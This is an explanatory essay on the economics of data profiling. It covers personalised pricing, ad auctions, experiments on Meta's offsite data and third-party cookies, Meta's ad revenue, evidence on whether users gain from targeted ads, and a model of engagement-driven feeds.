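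Personalised pricing can lower the price for most customers while leaving customers as a group worse off. Suppose two people would pay up to $100 for a service and three would pay up to $60. If the firm must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $60, which brings in $300 and leaves the first two people with a surplus of $40 each. If it can instead estimate each person's limit and charge $5 less, three customers pay $55 and the other two pay $95. The firm's revenue rises to $355, and the customers' total surplus falls from $80 to $25.

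Whether personalised pricing is unfair depends partly on who pays more. Dubé and Misra note that it can raise total welfare under standard measures that give extra weight to equality. If the people who pay less are poorer, many would see it as an improvement. But people who are willing to pay more aren't always richer. They may need the product urgently or have no time to compare shops.

At the end of 2025, US law did not generally forbid setting prices from personal data, although anti-discrimination law restricted some differences in price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires many businesses to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, with exceptions for insurers and some others. A shopper who sees the notice can look elsewhere, but she may still not know whether she is paying more or less than other people.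 The law also does not address the problem in Kaye's model, because a hotel that raises its price for everyone isn't using any guest's data to set it.

Legislators could instead restrict the data, but shops use the same browsing history for rankings and prices. Jin (2024), in *Discussion of Korganbekova & Kuber “Balancing User Privacy and Personalization”*, asks whether it is worth giving up useful rankings to limit personalisation in prices, coupons and advertising. A rule aimed only at prices would avoid this trade-off. Restricting data may also fail to protect shoppers from high prices. In Dubé and Misra's simulations, consumer surplus sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the firm's data became more detailed, so a law that left firms with less detailed profiles could make customers worse off.

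## What targeted advertising earns for advertisers, publishers and platforms

Shops like Wayfair use profiles to sell to people already on their pages. Most advertisers have to find their customers elsewhere, so they pay platforms and publishers to show their ads. Profiles let advertisers spend their money on the people most likely to buy, and platforms and publishers can charge more for reaching those people.

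### How an ad auction works

When the clerk opens her news page, software auctions the space between the stories before the page has finished loading. On Meta's apps, each advertiser has already chosen an action it wants, such as a click or a purchase, and its bid is what it will pay for that action. The software predicts the chance that this particular person will take the action if she sees the ad. It adds a quality term, which is lower for ads that people tend to hide or report, and shows the ad with the highest total:

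total = bid × P(action) + quality.

If an advertiser bids $30 for an enrolment and each showing of its ad has a 2% chance of producing one, it is in effect offering 60 cents per showing.

Suppose a bookkeeping course bids $30 per enrolment, a running-shoe shop bids $20 per sale, and both ads have a quality term of zero. Each time the clerk sees the course ad, there is a 2% chance that she enrols, and each time she sees the shoe ad, there is a 0.5% chance that she buys. For her colleague, a keen runner, the chances are 0.2% and 2.5%. Without profiles, the platform knows only the averages, 1.1% for the course and 1.5% for the shoes. The last two columns show what to expect from 1,000 showings to people like each of them, if advertisers pay their full bid for every sale.

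| | Total for course | Total for shoes | Winner | Sales | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, without profiles | $0.33 | $0.30 | Course | 20 | $600 |
| Colleague, without profiles | $0.33 | $0.30 | Course | 2 | $60 |
| Clerk, with profiles | $0.60 | $0.10 | Course | 20 | $600 |
| Colleague, with profiles | $0.06 | $0.50 | Shoes | 25 | $500 |

Profiles raise sales from 22 to 45 and the platform's revenue from $660 to $1,100. The whole gain comes from the platform no longer showing the course to the runner.

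The quality term can change which ad wins. If so many people hid the shoe ad that the platform deducted $0.45, the ad's total for the colleague would fall to $0.05 and he would see the course ad instead. The platform would expect to earn less from that showing, but it may keep people who would otherwise get tired of bad ads and leave.

Better prediction does not always raise the platform's revenue. In many ad auctions, the winner pays only the smallest amount that would have won. Under that rule, profiles would cut revenue in this example from $600 to $160. Without profiles, the course has to beat the shoe shop's bid of $0.30 for every showing. With profiles, the course has to beat only $0.10 to reach the clerk, and the shoe shop only $0.06 to reach the runner.

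More competition reverses this result. If a second course bid $27.50 and a second shoe shop bid $18, with the same chances of a sale as their rivals, profiles would raise revenue from $605 to $1,000. A platform therefore gains most from good predictions when several advertisers want the same kind of person, which should usually be the case on a service with millions of advertisers.

### Measuring the value of offsite data

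Meta can see whether the clerk clicks on an ad, but most purchases happen outside its apps. To predict purchases, it relies on offsite data, a record of what people do on other websites and apps. A shop can install a few lines of code, called a pixel, that notify Meta when someone buys something. Meta's software uses these purchases to work out what likely buyers have in common, then spends more of the shop's budget on showing ads to similar people.

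*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a Facebook page that only women like. The software would learn to show the page's ads mostly to women, which is also how ad delivery skew can arise.

To measure what offsite data is worth, the researchers ran experiments inside 70,909 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram for a week in autumn 2021. In each campaign they set aside two random samples, each with 5% of the target audience and 5% of the budget. Meta aimed the ads in the first sample at people likely to buy, as usual, and those in the second at people likely to click, whom it can identify using data from its own apps. Within each sample, a random 10% of people could not see the campaign's ads. When the campaign won an auction for one of these people, Meta showed the ad that had come second.

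The group without ads is needed because some people would have bought anyway. Suppose a campaign spends $690 on a sample in which 9,000 people can see its ads and 1,000 cannot. If 90 of the 9,000 buy, each buyer seems to have cost $7.67. But if 8 of the 1,000 also buy, about 72 of the 9,000 would have bought without the ads. The other 18 are incremental customers, who bought only because of the ads, and each cost about $38.

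The actual median cost was $38.16 per incremental customer, or about 26 incremental customers for every $1,000 spent. When Meta aimed the ads at likely clickers instead, the median campaign gained 6.2 fewer customers per $1,000. Subtracting these from the median raises the cost per customer by 31%, to $49.93. An advertiser with the median weekly budget of $1,259 would then gain 25 new customers a week instead of 33.

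About 90% of campaigns would have done worse if their ads had been targeted at likely clickers instead of likely buyers. The rest would have done better, possibly because software that looks for likely buyers also finds people who were going to buy anyway. A tenth of campaigns paid more than about $242 per incremental customer, or gained none, while another tenth paid less than $6.

### How far to trust the 31%

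Most of the experiments were tiny. The median campaign had seven buyers among people who could see its ads and none among those who couldn't. The researchers therefore pooled the campaigns and estimated which spread of true effects would best explain such noisy results. Without this step, the estimated median cost would have risen by 55%, from $23.63 to $36.69. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier presentation of the same experiment, put the increase at 35%. The loss clearly seems large for most advertisers, but its estimated size depends on the statistical method.

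In the second sample, Meta stopped predicting purchases but still used other offsite data to predict who would click, so losing all offsite data would probably cost advertisers more than the experiment found. However, the experiment's click model was slightly worse than the one Meta normally uses, which would make the estimated loss too high. In a separate test, the experiment's model had a 10% higher cost per purchase than the normal one, but adjusting for this made little difference to the main result.

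The results cover advertisers who use the method as Meta recommends, with at least 50 expected purchases a week. About 63% of campaigns in the original sample fell below that threshold. When Wernerfelt and colleagues included them, the cost of an incremental customer was higher but the percentage increase was similar.

A more important limitation is that the experiment estimates what happens when one advertiser loses the data and its competitors keep it. If all advertisers lost it, each ad shown would be worth less to them, so ad prices might fall and offset part of the harm. Some of an advertiser's incremental customers may also come from its rivals, and those sales do not add to the total.

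Two of the four researchers, Nils Wernerfelt and Robert Moakler, worked for Meta during the research, and Moakler owns shares in it. Meta benefits when regulators believe that advertisers need this data. It could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block publication because of the findings. The other two researchers report no financial relationship with the company. The sample was unusually representative, though, because advertisers were included unless they opted out, and only 6% of those who saw the notice did.

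### Small and large advertisers

The researchers conclude that small advertisers lose most, which is true in customers per dollar but not in percentages.

| | Advertisers with low spending | Advertisers with high spending |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental customers per $1,000 | 80.9 | 13.5 |
| Customers lost per $1,000 without purchase data | 17.6 | 3.8 |
| Cost per incremental customer, with the data | $12.37 | $74.06 |
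| Cost per incremental customer, without it | $15.82 | $103.03 |
| Increase in cost | 28% | 39% |

Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the number of customers lost to the percentages, which are harder to interpret because they divide one median by another. But a customer may be worth much more to high-spending advertisers, who are willing to pay about six times as much to get one. If each customer is worth roughly what the advertiser pays, low-spending advertisers lose about $218 of value for every $1,000 spent, and high-spending advertisers lose about $281.

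The groups are also a rough guide to business size. "Small" means an advertiser spent less than about $13,500 on Meta in the previous eight weeks, so the group could include a large company that was only trying out the platform. But small businesses tend to rely more on online ads, so they may find it harder to replace the customers they lose.

The researchers also looked at purchases in one week six months later. The median cost of an incremental customer who bought in that week was about $113 when Meta had aimed the ads at likely buyers. In the 2023 analysis, that cost was 16% higher without purchase data. Offsite data seems to bring in customers who keep buying, though some may have returned because they saw more ads in the meantime.

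### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, so platforms lost much of their offsite data about iPhone users. The change affected every advertiser who wanted to reach those users, so it usefully complements an experiment that changed one campaign at a time.

Wernerfelt and colleagues cite analysts' estimate that the big ad platforms lost more than $140 billion in market value after the change. Market value reflects investors' guesses about many future years, so this figure doesn't measure lost sales. In February 2022 David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year, or about 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta made this estimate while it was campaigning against the prompt, and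 outsiders could not check it.

*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), by Guy Aridor and colleagues, looked at the effect on online shops. It found that shops that had relied heavily on Meta's ads lost revenue compared with shops that had relied on them less. When people refuse tracking, Meta can no longer see some of the sales its ads produce, so its figures understate how well the ads work. The shops' own accounts avoid this problem because they record those sales too. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and shopping habits were changing quickly in 2021 as pandemic restrictions ended, so other differences between the shops may explain part of the gap.

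The prompt also affected the offsite-data experiment a few months later. Meta couldn't observe purchases by people who had refused tracking, so the experiment didn't count them. If these people responded to the ads as others did, the true cost of an incremental customer was lower than $38.16.

### What a cookie is worth to a publisher

Newspapers that sell ad space often rely on third-party cookies, which let an ad company follow a browser across many sites. With a cookie, an advertiser may learn that a person reading about rents has been watching accounting lessons. Without one, it knows little more than the page's topic and the reader's rough location. Estimates of what the extra information is worth to publishers range from almost nothing to half their ad revenue.

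The lowest estimate comes from *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019), which analysed millions of ad sales during a week in 2016 on websites owned by one large US media company. After adjusting for other differences between the sales, the paper found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad.

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) studied Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting through AdChoices, an industry scheme. Ads shown to them brought in 52% less revenue than comparable ads shown to other people. Only 0.23% of ads shown in the United States went to people who had opted out.

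In a 2019 test, Google switched off third-party cookies for a random share of traffic to 500 of the largest publishers that used its ad service. Average revenue from that traffic fell by 52%, and the median publisher lost 64%.

The most recent of the four estimates is about halfway between the extremes. In 2024, Google's Chrome browser removed third-party cookies for some randomly chosen users and gave part of this group replacement technologies, known as Privacy Sandbox, meant to support targeting without following individuals from site to site. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) found that publishers' revenue fell by about 29% without cookies. The replacements recovered about 4% of that loss, so a publisher that earned $100 with cookies would earn about $71 without them and about $72 with the replacements.

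Some of these figures are gains from having a cookie and others are losses from not having one, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is. The table gives both measures.

| Estimate | How cookies or targeting came to be missing | Loss without | Gain with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti | Varied between users of one company's sites | about 4% | 4% |
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | Users opted out | 52% | 108% |
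| Google | Random test, 500 publishers | 52% | 108% |
| Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi | Random test in Chrome | about 29% | about 41% |

The choice of publisher explains part of the disagreement. Marotta and colleagues studied a single company, and advertisers may already learn a good deal about an established publisher's readers from its pages. Someone reading a page about mortgages is probably interested in mortgages, whatever her browsing history. On a site with no particular subject, the cookie may be almost the only information an advertiser has about the reader. The study's result could therefore be correct for that company but a poor guide to the whole market.

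The 4% and the AdChoices estimate also rest on comparisons between people who may differ in other ways. Someone who deletes cookies or finds the opt-out page probably cares more about privacy than most people, and may be less likely to click on ads. Both teams adjusted for the differences they could observe. Google's test and the Chrome experiment are better evidence because they were randomised. However, Google had a financial interest in showing that cookies matter when it published its result in 2019. By 2024, advertisers had spent years preparing for the end of cookies, which may be one reason the later loss was smaller.

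All four estimates compare the price of an ad for a user who can be tracked with the price for one who can't, while advertisers could still track most people. They do not show how much total ad spending would fall if cookies disappeared. For example, if advertisers have $100 to spend on 100 readers, they might pay $1 to reach each. If one reader loses her cookie, they may offer only 50 cents to reach her and spend the rest on the other 99. An experiment comparing her with the others would measure a loss of about 50%. But if all 100 readers lose their cookies, advertisers have no tracked readers to switch to, and those who still want to spend $100 will still pay $1 per reader. If they spend 20% less because ads have become less effective, publishers lose 20% of their ad revenue.

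A small experiment can therefore exaggerate what publishers would lose from a general ban. But advertisers might move their budgets to Meta, Google search or Amazon, which can target ads using what people do on their own services. Publishers would then lose money even if total ad spending stayed the same. The randomised tests are good evidence that a single tracked reader is worth considerably more to a publisher than an untracked one, but none of the four can show how much publishers as a group would lose without tracking.

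### Meta's revenue and the gains it reports

Meta earns almost all its revenue from ads. The table lists its results for four quarters and the improvements in ad performance it reported alongside them.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Ad revenue | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $59.9bn | $58.1bn | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, over 1% more conversions on Instagram, and a 3% higher conversion rate on Instagram from another new model |
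| January to March 2026 | $56.3bn | $55.0bn | Over 6% higher conversion rate for ads meant to bring people to a web page, and 1.6% higher across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram |
| April to June 2026 | $60.8bn | $59.4bn | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| July to September 2026 | $64.6bn | $63.1bn | Nearly 5% more conversions for advertisers who followed the advice of Meta's AI assistant |

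The first three rows come from Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* and *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (all 2026). Meta (2026) gives the total for the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) gives that quarter's ad revenue and the figure for the assistant.

The second-quarter gains are the largest. If both percentages cover the same ads, conversions per click rose by about 7%, so the new system did more than find people who click on everything. Meta attributed the improvement to combining its main ad-ranking model, GEM, with models that analyse how people respond to ads and ordinary posts together. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reports that in late October Meta was still promoting its ad system with these second-quarter figures.

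Meta selects ads in stages, much as feeds select posts. According to Hutchinson, Andromeda first finds ads that might suit a person, and GEM uses the person's history with ads to estimate which are most relevant. A newer system, GenRecs, can match people with ads even when the ads have little history, which helps with the cold-start problem. Meta also described a model that saves computing power by using its most demanding calculations only when a conversion looks likely.

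These gains are relative to Meta's previous models, which also used profiles, so little can be inferred from them about what Meta would earn without profiling. They also can't simply be added up, since each covers different apps, types of ad or actions.

The third-quarter figure has a different, weaker baseline. Meta compared advertisers who followed its assistant's advice with similar businesses that didn't, and the first group may have been putting more effort into their campaigns anyway. Meta said these advertisers got their extra conversions at the same cost per conversion and increased their spending by 9%. But spending 9% more for 5% more conversions would raise the cost of each by about 4%, so the two percentages probably cover different periods or groups.

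More conversions also don't necessarily mean more customers gained through advertising. Meta sells an option that optimises ads for incremental conversions, meaning those that wouldn't have happened without the ad, and said the latest version produced 24% more of them than its standard method. If so, the standard method spends some of the budget on people who would have bought anyway, as the offsite-data experiment also suggested.

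It is hard to tell how much of Meta's revenue growth comes from better targeting. Ad revenue grew by 27% in the second quarter of 2026, when people saw 14% more ads than a year earlier and the average price per ad was 12% higher. EconoTimes reports that in the third quarter the number of ads rose by 10% and the price by 14%. Growth in the number of ads mainly reflects more users, more time spent and more ad space. Better targeting should mostly raise the price, because advertisers will pay more for an ad that is more likely to lead to a sale. But Meta also credited the higher price to a stronger economy and exchange rates, and in the third quarter it did not say how much of its growth came from AI.

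Higher revenue also isn't all profit. Meta's costs rose by 68% in the third quarter, to $51.6 billion. Almost $10 billion of that was a charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without it, costs would still have risen by about 36%, faster than revenue. Much of this spending went on AI projects unrelated to ads.

The European Union may eventually provide a better comparison. Under pressure from regulators there, Meta offers users a version of its apps with "less personalized ads", which use less of their data. Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to this option could significantly reduce its European revenue, and in January 2026 it announced that it had agreed on such changes with the European Commission (Meta, 2026). The warning suggests that detailed profiles are worth a lot to the company, but Meta gave no figure for the possible loss, and companies have legal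 reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. A useful estimate would compare revenue per user between people randomly offered the two kinds of ads.

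## Whether users gain from targeted advertising

Advertisers and platforms earn money from profiles, but users don't pay for the ads they see, so there is no price to measure what the ads are worth to them. The ad industry says users benefit because they see more relevant ads, spend less time searching for products, and get free services funded by the ads.

A higher click-through rate is some evidence of relevance, but it doesn't show that people found something better or cheaper than they would have found anyway. To show that targeting saves effort, researchers would need to find that people who see targeted ads reach what they want sooner than people who see untargeted ones, and are at least as happy with it. The claim about free services depends on which services would disappear if companies could still sell ads but couldn't target them.

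### Targeted ads compared with a search

In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) compared products in targeted ads with alternatives. In 2021 they asked 487 Americans to visit websites that often show behaviourally targeted ads and copy the links from three ads for physical products. For each of the 1,169 usable ads, research assistants searched Google for a similar product and picked a result at random. Usually at least a week later, participants rated the advertised products, the search results and random products from ads that other participants had seen. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

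| | Targeted ad | Search result | Random product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the participant | 4.01 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Intention to buy | 3.16 | 3.05 | 2.79 |
| Fairness of the price | 4.45 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Familiarity with the seller | 3.42 | 4.19 | 3.00 |

Search results are the right comparison for a shopper deciding whether to buy from an ad, but random products are better for measuring the benefit of targeting because they are closer to what she would see in an untargeted ad. Targeted ads were rated only 0.43 points more relevant than random products, and still no better than neutral.

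A year later the researchers repeated the study with 490 people and found the same patterns. This time they also asked whether participants had searched for the product in the previous four weeks. After they adjusted for this, the advantage of targeted ads over random products disappeared. Advertisers may therefore have been showing people mostly products they were already looking for. If the hospital clerk searched for desk lamps yesterday, a lamp ad will seem relevant today even if it tells her nothing new. It could still help her by offering a better price.

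In the 2021 study, similar products from search results cost about 10% less on average than the advertised ones. Differences in quality could explain this, so the researchers also compared identical products. In an earlier draft (2022), they report that the price in the ad was 7.75% below the average of the other sellers on the first page of results, but 7.9% above the cheapest. For example, a lamp advertised for $54 would cost $58.50 on average from the other sellers and $50 from the cheapest, so a shopper who compares prices can do better than the ad.

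Sellers in targeted ads were also more likely to have an F grade, or no grade, from the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that rates businesses. A missing grade may only mean that a company is small. On a customer review site, sellers in ads averaged 3.41 stars and sellers in search results 3.54, a small but statistically significant difference. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues estimated how much participants would benefit from each kind of product, based on their stated intentions to buy. Products from ads had the highest estimated benefit before participants learned about the quality of the sellers, and products from search results had the highest afterwards. Random products had the lowest both times.

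In the study, ads introduced people to smaller and less familiar sellers, who may struggle to appear in search results. This helps shoppers if the sellers are good. The study measured what people said they would buy rather than what they bought. It also covered only display ads in desktop browsers, so ads on social media could be better or worse for shoppers.

### Facebook with and without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users for as long as they use the service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this experiment to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to users. In spring 2022 they asked 53,083 users in 13 countries, some with ads and some without, whether they would deactivate their accounts for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. Participants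 knew that some of those who accepted would get a real offer, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The sum that half of a group would refuse is the group's median valuation of Facebook.

Users placed a median value of $31.95 a month on Facebook without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with ads lowering Facebook's value to users by up to $3.06 a month or raising it by up to $1.25. Facebook's monthly revenue per user was then about $5 in Europe and $16 in the United States and Canada, so any harm to users in those regions was probably smaller than that revenue.

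People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without ads, but did not value it detectably less. An analyst who measured welfare by time spent would have concluded that the ads harmed users.

This experiment compares targeted ads with no ads, so it provides little evidence about targeting itself. Targeted ads might be useful enough to offset the annoyance, in which case untargeted ads would make Facebook less valuable to users. Or people might scroll past ads whatever they are for, in which case targeting would matter little to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the data behind the ads. The experiment also removed only the ads, so unease about data collection could have lowered valuations in both groups.

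Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and another had worked there during the research. Only about 4% of the people who saw the survey invitation answered the main question, although weighting the answers to represent all users made little difference to the results.

### Replacing or blocking ads

For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for one group, reducing the number they saw by 82%. For another group, it replaced targeted ads with ads that Facebook had recently chosen for other people, without changing their number or position. Each group had its own control group.

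Hiding the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks. Replacing them reduced clicks on ads and, over 19 weeks, time on Facebook by 13%. This suggests that people prefer targeted ads to irrelevant ones. However, a combined index of time spent and posts viewed fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, a small change compared with the ordinary variation in use. Replacing the ads also had no detectable effect on how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, but that comparison included fewer than 1,000 people, so it could have missed a sizeable change.

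The experiment probably overstates what users would lose without profiling, because its baseline was ads targeted at other people. Those might include an ad for a dentist in another state, whereas a platform without profiles would more likely choose ads with broad appeal. The participants had also joined by responding to a Facebook ad, which suggests that they were more receptive to ads than most people.

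Experiments with ad blockers give a less favourable picture of ads. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026), in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, describe a field experiment in which people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases, while people who removed theirs became less satisfied with their recent purchases. They also cite a study that found substantially fewer fraud complaints after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites research by Vilma Todri showing that people with ad blockers spend less online and buy less from brands that are new to them. Lower spending could mean that people make fewer purchases they regret or that they discover fewer products they would like. Ad blockers remove untargeted ads too, so the ad-blocker results also can't isolate the effect of targeting.

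An experiment now under way should come closer to showing whether users gain from targeted advertising. *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) describes the plan. For three months, 1,200 Americans will see no display ads, ads chosen only to suit the page, or ordinary targeted ads. Comparing the last two groups will show what targeting adds over a realistic alternative. The researchers will measure how long people take to find and buy what they want, and how satisfied they are. The experiment is due to run until May 2027, and it may miss modest effects. If 7% of shopping sessions end in a purchase, it can reliably detect only a change of at least about 3 percentage points.

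### What people say and what they choose

Surveys are another way to find out whether people value targeting. *Public Attitudes Towards Algorithmic Personalization and Use of Personal Data Online*, a 2021 paper by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues, surveyed over 1,000 people in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States. Most accepted personalised entertainment and shopping recommendations, but people objected to personalised political campaigning and the use of sensitive information. Those in Germany and Britain also objected to personalised news. People were generally more willing to accept personalised services than the data collection behind them.

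Survey answers about targeted advertising depend on how the ads are described. EMARKETER's *Consumers across all ages are rejecting personalized ads* reports an August 2025 survey for Verve, an advertising company. In most age groups, the most common reaction to "personalized" ads was negative. Yet 76% of respondents said they pay attention to "relevant" ads, and two in three said such ads help them discover products. Advertisers often make ads relevant by personalising them, so respondents may have been judging much the same practice under a more attractive name.

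People's choices about tracking depend heavily on the default, so they aren't necessarily a better guide to what people want than their survey answers. Few Americans opted out of targeting through AdChoices, whereas many iPhone users refused tracking when Apple asked them directly. Suppose that out of 100 people, 15 want targeted ads, 35 don't, and 50 won't bother to change a setting. With the same preferences, companies can track 65 of them if tracking is on by default, but only 15 if it is off.

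The wording of a prompt also affects whether people agree to tracking. Apple's prompt uses the word "track", and more people would probably agree if it offered them more relevant ads instead. EU law often requires consent for tracking, but websites can design their requests to make agreeing easier than refusing. Moradi and colleagues cite a study of over 900 news sites in Europe and the United States, which found that such designs became less common after governments intervened.

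Demand for ad-free subscriptions also does not clearly show what users think of targeting. Meta offers Europeans such a subscription, but people who turn it down may dislike targeting and still not want to pay, while subscribers may be tired of ads of any kind. Choosing free, less personalised ads would be better evidence of a dislike of targeting. But when Meta introduced this option in 2024, users could not skip some of the ads for several seconds, so they had to accept more interruption in return for more privacy.

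Agreeing to tracking can also change how many ads people see. In the American Marketing Association's *Ad Nauseam* (2024), a researcher explains that if ads are very effective, firms will show more of them to people who opt in. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) reports that Facebook's "See less" control, by contrast, had a limited effect on the ads people saw. People who ignore the control may therefore dislike the ads but have learned that using it hardly helps.

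People may also not know what they prefer until they have tried the alternatives. *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization* (2026) is the registration of a planned field experiment that would have people switch between ad settings and test whether their preferences change.

### Whether targeting pays for free services

Free services could still sell ads without profiles, so targeting contributes only the revenue they would lose without it, which is far less than their total ad revenue. Suppose a news site earns £100,000 a month from ads and costs £75,000 to run. Losing 10% of its ad revenue would reduce the owner's profit but readers would keep the site, while losing 40% would force it to cut costs, charge readers or close. Existing estimates of publishers' losses don't show which of these outcomes a general limit on targeting would cause.

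Researchers have also looked at whether free services became scarcer after rules or companies limited tracking. Moradi and colleagues review studies of five such cases.

| Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| GDPR, apps on Google Play | The rate of new apps fell by 47%, and about a third of existing apps left |
| GDPR, European news sites | No significant effect on the amount of new content |
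| Apple's tracking prompt | The number of apps fell, then recovered to above its earlier level |
| Google's limits on tracking in children's games | Developers updated these games less and were more likely to drop them |
| End of behavioural tracking on children's YouTube videos | Channels posted fewer children's videos, and 42% of those with mixed content stopped making any |

The reviewers conclude that limits on tracking have done little harm to free services, and point out that many of the apps that left Google Play had few users. But they also report that the rate of successful new apps fell about as much as the rate of new apps overall, which is harder to dismiss. The GDPR imposed other costs on developers, so the loss of targeting may explain only part of the fall. Cheyre and Acquisti, two of the three reviewers, worked on some of the studies they cite in support of regulation.

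The two children's cases are the most direct tests, because they restricted targeting for a particular kind of content. They suggest that targeting pays for some free services, but they probably overstate the effect of a general limit, since a YouTube channel could switch to videos for adults and keep its targeted ads. Apple's prompt may understate it, because developers could still track everyone who agreed.

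If a service closed, its users could lose far more than it earns from them. In the Facebook experiment, the median user valued a month of access at about $31, roughly ten times the company's average monthly revenue per user worldwide. But a profitable platform that lost targeting would be more likely to show extra ads than to close. If each ad brought in 20% less, the platform would need 25% more ads to earn the same amount, assuming the extra ads didn't lower prices further. Someone who now sees 13 ads among 87 posts would then see about 16. Hiding most ads increased use only slightly, so a few more ads would probably not drive many people away.

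Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate a Facebook that charged a subscription instead of showing ads. Users were better off with the free version, mainly because ads bothered them much less than paying did. Targeting mattered more for profit, because it let the platform charge advertisers different prices for reaching different people.

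## Whether engagement on social media feeds reflects satisfaction

Social media platforms use profiles to choose both the ads and the posts between them. People spend more time on a feed when an algorithm ranks it for them, but this may not mean that the feed serves them better. The argument that it does is that nobody forces them to keep scrolling. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

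Engagement on social media is a less reliable sign of satisfaction than repeat buying is for many products. Someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it, but Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop for academics and platform staff, quotes this remark. Many participants had also found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality.

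### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will move it out of reach. Refilling it because the guest ate so much could make things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

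In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to what is on the screen and, with probability p, moves on to the next item. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when the impulsive self doesn't act. While the user is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but the impulsive self may keep her watching.

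On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. So

length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose each short video the hospital clerk watches is worth 1.5 to her while she is interested, and W is 1. The table compares four versions of her feed.

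| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Value to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | about 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The more interesting feed and the harder-to-stop feed both raise a user's viewing from 10 videos to 14, but the first raises the value she gets by 40% and the second cuts it by 80%. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. With the last feed, she would watch 19 videos in a visit and end up worse off by 4, so she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

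Content that is hard to stop watching can still be good for users. If v rises with p, say v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the clerk does best when p is 0.5, where she watches 11 videos and gets a value of 6. But a platform that maximised her viewing would raise p to about 0.9. She would then watch nearly 19 videos and be no better off than if she had never opened the app.

In the model, the platform aims to make its users happy but wrongly treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem by itself.

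The model can't show how often this happens on real platforms. It also treats the reflective self's view as the person's true interest, which is debatable. Someone who means to read about pensions but spends the evening enjoying dog videos hasn't necessarily chosen badly. The model also assumes that people know roughly what a visit is worth to them, so nobody keeps returning to an app that makes them worse off, although people with strong habits might.

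### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested ranked feeds by replacing them with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. They did this during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Over three months, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

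People with the chronological feed saw more political posts on both Facebook and Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But Facebook users also saw less uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

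The attitudes emphasised are political, so the results are weak evidence about whether people liked the chronological feed less. Someone who spends 20% less time on Facebook may be bored, or she may have seen what she came for and left.

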